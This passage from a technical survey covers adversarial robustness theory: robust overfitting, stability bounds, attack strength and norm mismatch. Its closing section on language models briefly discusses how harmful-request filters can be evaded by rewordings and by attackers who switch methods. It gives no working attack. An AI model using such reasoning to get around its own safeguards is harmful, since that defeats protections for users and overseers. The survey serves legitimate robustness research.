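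A similar problem affects the results for CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, although photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple descriptions of their contents. Sets for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions, and so did the set for a meaningless string of letters.

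The study gives good evidence that even the most robust networks confidently accept a far wider variety of inputs than people would. It does not directly support the conjecture about network size, because the 3,060 dimensions describe a network's responses and cannot be substituted for $k$ in Li and colleagues' formulas. It also does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, because nobody had trained any of the 18 networks for low dimension. Training networks directly for low dimension, with the design, the data and the scale of the scores held fixed, would show whether robust accuracy rises as a result.

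## Overfitting during adversarial training

A network's robustness depends on when training stops as well as on its size. In 2020 Rice and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, further adversarial training raises a network's accuracy on attacked training images but lowers it on attacked test images. They called this robust overfitting.

Ordinary training rarely overfits this way. Practitioners usually train for as long as they can, and test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits every training image.

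### How much robustness late training costs

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues used a standard schedule of 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1, then 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001. Robust test error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose. The same thing happened on other datasets. The table gives results for attacks in the maximum norm, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

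| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Ordinary test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training a public network, and they fluctuated a lot. On the three smaller datasets, ordinary test error fell slightly while robust test error rose, so someone who tested only on unaltered images would not have noticed the rise.

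Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent gains from newer algorithms. The 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which had looked like a clear advance over standard adversarial training, came from a network saved partway through training. When they ran TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. Standard adversarial training reached 42.3% when it was stopped at its best point and tested with the same network design and attack.

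Using the test images to choose when to stop training is a form of cheating, but it is easy to avoid. With 1,000 held-out training images used instead, a ResNet-18 reached a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point where its test error was lowest. None of the usual remedies for overfitting did as well without early stopping. Their robust test errors at the end of training were 48.8% for blanking out random squares of each image, 49.1% for blending pairs of images, and 55.2% for tuned weight decay.

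### Bounds that contain no clock

A bound for a whole hypothesis class applies equally to a network partway through training and to the same network at the end. Bounds that use the trained weights can change during training, since weight norms may grow, but computing them requires training the network first. They also don't include the number of training steps, so they can't be used to predict when robust accuracy will peak.

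Algorithmic stability does involve time. Suppose we train a network on 50,000 images including the ship photograph, then replace the ship with another random image and train again. The second network was not trained on the ship, so its loss on the ship is a test loss, while the first network's loss on it is a training loss. Averaged over all such replacements, the difference between the two losses equals the expected generalization gap. If replacing one example never changes the loss on any image by more than some amount, the expected gap cannot exceed that amount.

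In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer used this idea to bound the gap of ordinary training. Their simplest result assumes a convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere) whose slope changes gradually. For such a loss, a small enough step never moves the two runs' weights further apart when both runs use the same image, as they do at almost every step. The weights can separate only when the runs reach the replaced image, about once in $n$ steps. After $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, the gap is at most $2L^2\alpha T/n$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the weights.

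### The kink in the adversarial loss

The slope of the adversarial loss changes abruptly in places, even if the slope of the ordinary loss changes gradually. For example, suppose a linear classifier has a single weight $w$, and the attacker can lower its score by $\epsilon|w|$. When $w$ crosses zero, the attacker switches direction and the slope of the loss jumps by $2\epsilon$.

This jump can move two runs further apart even when they use the same image. Suppose the loss is minus the score, the runs have weights of 0.01 and −0.01, the attack budget is 0.1 and the step size is 1. The ordinary part of the step moves both weights equally, but the attacker's part lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

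Xing, Song and Cheng argued in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021) that these kinks make adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. They applied an existing result for losses with kinks, which adds a term of order $L^2\alpha\sqrt T$ to the bound on the gap. That term doesn't depend on the attack budget, even though adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training when the budget is close to zero.

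Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, removed this flaw by measuring the size of the jump. If the gradient changes with the image at a rate of at most $L_z$, the jump is at most $2L_z\epsilon$. Each step can therefore add at most $2\alpha L_z\epsilon$ to the distance between the runs, and for a convex loss

$$\text{expected robust generalization gap}\ \le\ L\Big(2L_z\epsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t ,$$

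where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the ordinary bound. If $L$ and $L_z$ are both 1, the new term is about 1,600 times the ordinary one for 50,000 images and a budget of 8/255. The ordinary term shrinks with more data and the new one does not. Xiao and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins when the new term outgrows the benefit of further training.

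### Predicted growth and measured growth

The bound depends on the attack budget, and the measurements agree with this dependence. Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a constant learning rate of 0.01 with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets. This is modest support for the bound, because the same trend could be predicted from the fact that ordinary training rarely overfits.

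Xiao and colleagues also observed that the decline was close to proportional to $T$ at small budgets and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large ones, but they did not settle why. Their bound and the older one may explain the difference. Both apply under the same assumptions, and the older one becomes tighter after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Growth could therefore slow from $T$ to $\sqrt T$ 16 times sooner at a budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. However, the bounds are only upper limits, and Xiao and colleagues did not fit exponents to their curves.

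They describe the decline as lying between a lower bound of order $\epsilon\sqrt T$ and an upper bound of order $\epsilon T$. The lower bound is weaker than this suggests, because it comes from one artificial loss where each step separates the two runs along a different weight, so $T$ equal steps produce a distance of order $\sqrt T$. It also applies only to the distance between weights, and two networks with very different weights can still classify images alike.

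The standard learning-rate schedule is a harder test of the bound. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, so almost all its growth comes before the first cut in the learning rate.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Share of the bound's final value | Robust test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.1 | 94.8% | no robust overfitting yet |
| 101–150 | 0.01 | 4.7% | drops to 43.2%, then rises |
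| 151–200 | 0.001 | 0.5% | ends at 51.4% |

The upper bound can be correct, but it flattens just when robust overfitting starts. On SVHN, Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, and robust overfitting began before they reduced it. Smaller steps therefore seem to bring on robust overfitting, whereas in the bound they slow it down. This is possibly because large steps are too coarse to fit the details of individual images. Smoother learning rate schedules did not prevent the rise in robust test error either, and their lowest robust test error was higher.

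The new term also does not fit well with the effect of adding data. It does not change with the number of images, but Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting after they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs.

Real networks also violate the assumption of convexity. Xiao and colleagues have a version of their bound that doesn't need this assumption, but it requires a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, unlike the rates in these experiments. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Arora proved a bound like that of Xing and colleagues for two-layer networks, whose loss is nearly convex if they are wide enough. The required width grows with the square of the product of the step size and the number of steps. For images with a Euclidean norm of 30, about that of a CIFAR-10 image, and an activation whose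 slope changes at a rate of at most 1, a network with a million neurons would be wide enough for only about 110 steps of size 0.01.

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, presented in 2025, drops the usual assumptions about the adversarial loss. It traces robust overfitting to the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, and a tiny change in the gradient can flip a sign. This can hardly be the whole cause, because attacks limited by L2 distance normally don't take signs, and Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting there too, with error under attack on CIFAR-10 rising from 28.4% to 31.1%.

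Stability theory mostly explains robust overfitting after the fact. The 2021 and 2022 analyses followed the discovery, and the 2016 bound already grew with training time, although ordinary networks rarely get worse with longer training. Xiao and colleagues' theory does imply a testable prediction. When the new term dominates, the best stopping time is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt\epsilon)$, so quadrupling the attack budget should halve it. They compared how fast accuracy declined at different budgets, but not when it peaked.

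### Accurate on clean images, overfitted on attacked ones

Stability bounds also do not explain why a network that overfits badly under attack still does well on unaltered test images. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023; final version 2025) follow the training of a two-layer network on artificial images. In each image, one patch carries a signal of strength $\alpha$ that reveals the class, and the other patches are random noise. The attacker can remove nearly all the signal but cannot reverse it. Li and Li prove that training goes through three stages.

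1. The network learns the signal, which is strong in the unaltered images, until it classifies those correctly.
2. The signal stops growing in the weights, because so little of it is left in the attacked images.
3. The attacked training images still produce errors, so the network memorizes their noise, which is different in every image.

At the end of training, the network classifies unaltered test images by their signal. In attacked test images, the signal is too weak and the noise differs from that in the training images, so the robust error is at least about 50%. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network classified them all correctly even under attack. Its accuracy was 98.5% on unaltered test images and 17.5% on attacked ones.

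The attacker here is much stronger than in practice. Its budget in the simulation equals the signal strength, so it can erase the signal, and no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on attacked test images. The usual CIFAR-10 attack moves each pixel value by 8 steps, while the measured distance between classes would allow nearly 27. Li and Li also use "robust overfitting" to mean the gap itself. Their theorem explains how this gap can occur alongside good ordinary accuracy, but not why robust accuracy peaks and then falls.

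*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) extends the model to include such a fall. Some of its artificial images carry a second signal that the network cannot represent. The network keeps making errors on these images and memorizes their noise until the noise overpowers the signal it had learned.

They looked for similar images in CIFAR-10 by training 60 networks of each design, using six methods, and examining each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. All 60 large wide residual networks misclassified the same 1,559. Some images are bound to remain unfitted at the peak, but the overlap between networks is informative. If the number of these images determined how much a network overfits, large networks should overfit much less, but Rice and colleagues found a substantial rise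 in robust error at every width they tried.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some networks fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still generalize robustly, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that adversarial training can find such a solution for a two-layer transformer, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack. This guarantee no longer holds beyond a certain attack strength.

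### Which remedies came from the theory

Early stopping, averaging the weights over the course of training, and raising and then lowering the learning rate in a single short cycle all came from experiments. Practitioners used the last two before 2022. Xiao and colleagues then showed that averaging halves their bound on the gap, and that the cycle helps mainly because it needs fewer steps. Smoothing also came first from practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried it in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2020), partly by training networks on the softened predictions of other networks, a year before Xing and colleagues attributed the overfitting to the kinks.

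Theory did suggest some specific methods. Xing and colleagues designed an algorithm that adds noise during training to counter the kinks. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) rounds them off with a construction called the Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss $h(w)$ by

$$\min_u\Big[h(u)+\frac{1}{2\mu}\|u-w\|^2\Big].$$

The method turns the kink $\epsilon|w|$ into a parabola within $\mu\epsilon$ of zero, with straight lines outside. The paper reports that the method reduces robust overfitting in practice. Zhang and colleagues prove that it removes the $\sqrt T$ term from their bound, but each weight update then requires solving a separate training problem with its own attacks.

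Lee and Chung's theory leads to a rule for distillation, in which a network learns from a teacher network's probabilities instead of fixed labels. The rule predicts that the student will memorize noise in images it cannot learn robustly if the teacher is confident about them, but not if the teacher is uncertain. In their experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on those images was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Practitioners already knew that a teacher saved early in training often works better than a fully trained one. The new rule also applies to teachers of other designs and can identify a poor teacher before the student's training begins.

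## Attackers assumed in proofs and attackers met in practice

The stability bounds on robust overfitting concern the worst change an attacker could make, but Rice and colleagues measured overfitting with PGD, which can miss that change. Most theorems in robust learning differ in the same way from the experiments that researchers compare them with. Proofs also usually assume that the learner knows the perturbation set and that no change within it alters the correct label, but either assumption can fail in practice.

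### Attacks that miss the worst case

Training uses a few steps of PGD, and testing usually uses AutoAttack. Both attacks miss some errors, so the network looks more robust than it is. The errors missed on training images make the measured robust generalization gap too wide, while those missed on test images make it too narrow. If PGD finds 2% error on training images when the true rate is 5%, and AutoAttack finds 53% on test images when the true rate is 54%, the measured gap is 51 percentage points and the true gap is 49.

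*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much AutoAttack misses by comparing it with a larger combination of attacks on 30 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using 1,000 test images for each. In the maximum norm, at the usual budgets, the two robust accuracies differed by at most 0.9 points. In the l2 norm, the larger combination found more errors than AutoAttack. On the 13 networks not used to design it, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and for one ImageNet network from 20.3% to 15.5%. The close agreement in the maximum norm suggests that AutoAttack misses little there, but both combinations rely heavily on variants of PGD and may miss the same errors. Still, differences of a few points are small beside a gap of about 50 points, so imperfect attacks probably account for little of it.

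Inexact attacks are a bigger problem in the proofs. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) studies a vote similar to Montasser's bagging. The learner selects each training example with probability one half, fits a classifier that withstands every allowed change to the selected examples, and takes a majority vote over all possible selections. Suppose the learner trains without the ship photograph and the vote then fails on an altered ship. At least half of the classifiers fitted without the ship must be wrong on that altered image, while every classifier fitted with the ship is right on it. A classifier's errors therefore reveal which examples its selection left out. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so these errors cannot reveal many omissions.

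If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, at most $60d$ training examples can fail in this way when left out, and the expected robust risk after $n$ examples is at most about $60d/n$. With 50,000 images, this bound is below 1 only for VC dimensions up to 833. With the constants in Montasser's proof, the limit is less than 5. A wide residual network probably has a VC dimension of at least 25,000, which is above both limits. The proof also fails if PGD replaces the exact maximum, because a classifier fitted with the ship may still be wrong on the altered ship.

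### Networks trained for one norm and attacked in another

Scionis and colleagues also attacked each network under norms it had not been trained to resist. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Norm used in training | l1, budget 12 | l2, budget 0.5 | Maximum norm, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, a leading network from 2023 | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
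| Maximum norm, ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| l2, ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| l1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| All three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The network from 2023 is close to useless under the l1 attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual maximum-norm attack can change each of the 3,072 pixel values by at most about 0.03, for a total of 96. An l1 attack with a budget of 12 has a much smaller total, but it can move a dozen values across their whole range. Training against many tiny changes evidently gives the network little protection against a few large ones.

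Training against several norms helps but involves a trade-off. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) measured this trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training networks either on the strongest of several attacks or on all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that the better choice depends on the dataset. Its own method reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose among all three norms. The last row of the table shows a network from that project with 35.5% accuracy in the maximum norm alone, well below 47.0%. The two figures may come from different versions of the network, but stronger attacks may also explain part of the drop.

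Changes that no norm describes well are harder still. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over the years, but every network did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This criterion is severe, since a single combination of attack and strength, out of 180, can decide the result.

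When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking by robust accuracy. A complexity measure that ranks networks correctly at one budget may therefore rank them incorrectly at another.

None of these results contradicts a theorem about a single norm. Theorems that hold for every perturbation set are more relevant, because they also apply to the union of the three norms' perturbation sets. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that learning to resist the union takes no more data in the worst case than ordinary learning, if the learner is compared with the best classifier in the class against that union. The lower accuracy of networks trained on all three norms could then mean that no network of that design does well against all of them, or that training fails to find one. The bound is vacuous for these networks, so we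 can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

### Learning without knowing the perturbation set

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, replace the description of the perturbation set with a perfect attack, a procedure that finds a successful change whenever one exists. Their simplest method goes through the training images repeatedly, attacks the current classifier on each, and gives every successfully altered image to an online learner, which updates its classifier after each mistake. This resembles adversarial training, but the guarantee depends on a limit on the total number of mistakes the learner can make.

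The lowest possible limit on mistakes for a hypothesis class is its Littlestone dimension, which can be much larger than its VC dimension. The fever rules have VC dimension 1. If thermometers show tenths of a degree from 35 to 42, an opponent who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can force six mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is 6. With unlimited precision, the dimension is infinite. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with a perfect attack and an unknown perturbation set exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

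Networks with 40 million 32-bit weights have a Littlestone dimension of at most 1.28 billion, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidate networks eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. Such networks are therefore learnable in principle, but the bound is too large to be informative for 50,000 images. Gradient descent has no comparable limit on its mistakes. In 2021 Montasser and colleagues knew of no proof that adversarial training with PGD generalizes even to new PGD attacks. For imperfect attacks, their own method guarantees a low error only against future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker does not adapt.

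Partial knowledge of the perturbation set can also help the learner. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives the learner a finite list of candidate sets, one of which is correct. The mistake bounds grow with the logarithm of the list's length, which only doubles when the list grows from a thousand candidates to a million.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) makes the exact boundary of the perturbation set less important. It compares the learner's error under one perturbation set with the lowest error any predictor in the class achieves under a larger one, for example 8/255 against 9/255. This is useful when the budget is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't help when the attacker uses a different norm from the one the network was trained against.

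Montasser's thesis also covers an opponent who can choose any test inputs. The learner sees the unlabelled test inputs in advance and can refuse to classify some of them. It can then guarantee few errors, and few refusals on ordinary inputs, but it may refuse most of the altered ones.

### Attacks that change what the picture shows

Robust risk is based on comparing a network's prediction for an altered image with the original image's label, even if the altered image now looks like something else. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* includes a small test of how often this happens. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three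 people then labelled the unaltered versions.

The people labelled the altered images correctly 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did so 44% of the time. If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images.

They also counted the invalid images directly. An altered image was valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else. The others showed no clear object.

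The 10% estimate probably overstates the effect of the attack. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images too. Around 300 of their 954 errors would therefore have occurred without the attack.

The 90% figure may still overestimate human robustness, because the attack was not aimed at people and the labellers might also have made mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw. The sample was only three people, all of whom already knew the dataset, and the results may not carry over to larger photographs or to attacks on other networks.

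Even so, the study shows that zero robust risk is the wrong target for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. To reach it, a classifier would have to answer "cat" for a picture that people see as a bird, because the picture was altered from one of a cat. Such a classifier may well exist, since the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes are large enough to allow one. A theorem that assumes a classifier with zero robust risk can therefore apply and still describe an undesirable goal. Hanneke and Shaeiri also prove a version without this assumption, which compares the learner with the lowest robust risk in the hypothesis class, but altered images are still scored against their original labels.

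Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human robust accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid images explain much less of the robust generalization gap. If they accounted for ten points of the 53% robust test error of Schmidt and colleagues' network, 43 points would remain. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce invalid images. A network that fits those images has to memorize labels that contradict them, which could widen the gap, though it is unclear by how much.

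### Lowering a loss instead of counting errors

Many of the theorems concern error rates, whereas training minimizes a smooth substitute loss. In ordinary learning this is usually safe, because fully minimizing any of the common losses also minimizes the error rate if the hypothesis class is rich enough. Theorists call such a loss consistent.

Consistency can fail under attack. Suppose that ships and trucks are equally likely at every point of a small region and that the attacker can move any point to any other point in it. Answering "ship" everywhere gives a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible. Another classifier gives half of the points a score of +0.01, meaning "ship", and the other half a score of −0.01, meaning "truck". The attacker can move every ship to a point with a negative score and every truck to a point with a positive score, so the robust error is 100%. Yet the logistic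 loss under this attack is 0.698, barely above its minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

This example requires complete overlap between the classes, which CIFAR-10 does not have. Frank and Niles-Weed determined in 2023 which losses are consistent under attack for every two-class distribution, and Frank later studied convex losses for a given distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) bounds how quickly the robust error approaches its minimum as the loss approaches its own minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves guarantees for limited hypothesis classes, including guarantees for smooth losses designed for training under attack.

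Consistency only describes what happens as the loss approaches its minimum. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that it does not ensure that, of two networks, the one with the lower loss makes fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, though, lower loss does seem to go with fewer errors among similar networks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts robust accuracy from the loss on attacked test images, and it explained 98% of the variance. They used each training run only at its lowest loss, so this result does not cover networks that have overfitted.

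### Language models

A norm on pixel values can define a small change to an image. Text has no agreed equivalent, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request while a complete rewording can preserve it. Theorems that depend on distance therefore don't carry over directly to text. These include the limits from concentration of measure, the data requirement that grows with $\sqrt d$, the law of robustness and the certificates from randomized smoothing. One could measure the distance between a model's internal representations of two texts, but a small distance doesn't necessarily correspond to a change that a user can make.

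Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem does not require a measure of distance between inputs, because it holds for any rule that assigns each input a set of allowed alterations. They mention language models as a setting where attacks have taken new forms, but prove nothing specific to them. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, so it could apply to a filter that decides whether a request is harmful, with every rewording that keeps the request's purpose as the perturbation set. The main difficulty is that the learner must find filters that are right on every allowed rewording, and nobody can list all the rewordings or check a filter on all of them. The size of the perturbation set is a smaller obstacle. A text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has at most $100{,}000^{1000}$ alterations of the same length. The counting argument for finite perturbation sets uses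 the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 11,500, compared with 8,704 for a CIFAR-10 image.

PAC theorems also assume that the original inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Someone who tries to misuse a language model chooses the request as well as its wording. Ashkezari's online setting allows for this, and part of the theory covers any number of possible answers. If the perturbation set is known and some function in the class is always right, the best learner's maximum number of mistakes equals a version of the Littlestone dimension. For a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, this dimension is at most 112 billion, so the guarantee is finite but far too weak to be useful. The learner must also see the original request and the correct answer after each round.

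Salvatore and colleagues warn that making a model behave as desired on all possible image and text inputs may be even harder than solving adversarial examples for images.

The 2021 results of Montasser and colleagues also apply to text in principle, because they require an attack procedure rather than a description of the perturbation set. But no procedure finds every harmful rewording, and when the procedure is imperfect, the guarantee covers only an attacker who never changes methods. People who try to misuse a deployed language model can switch methods whenever an attempt fails.
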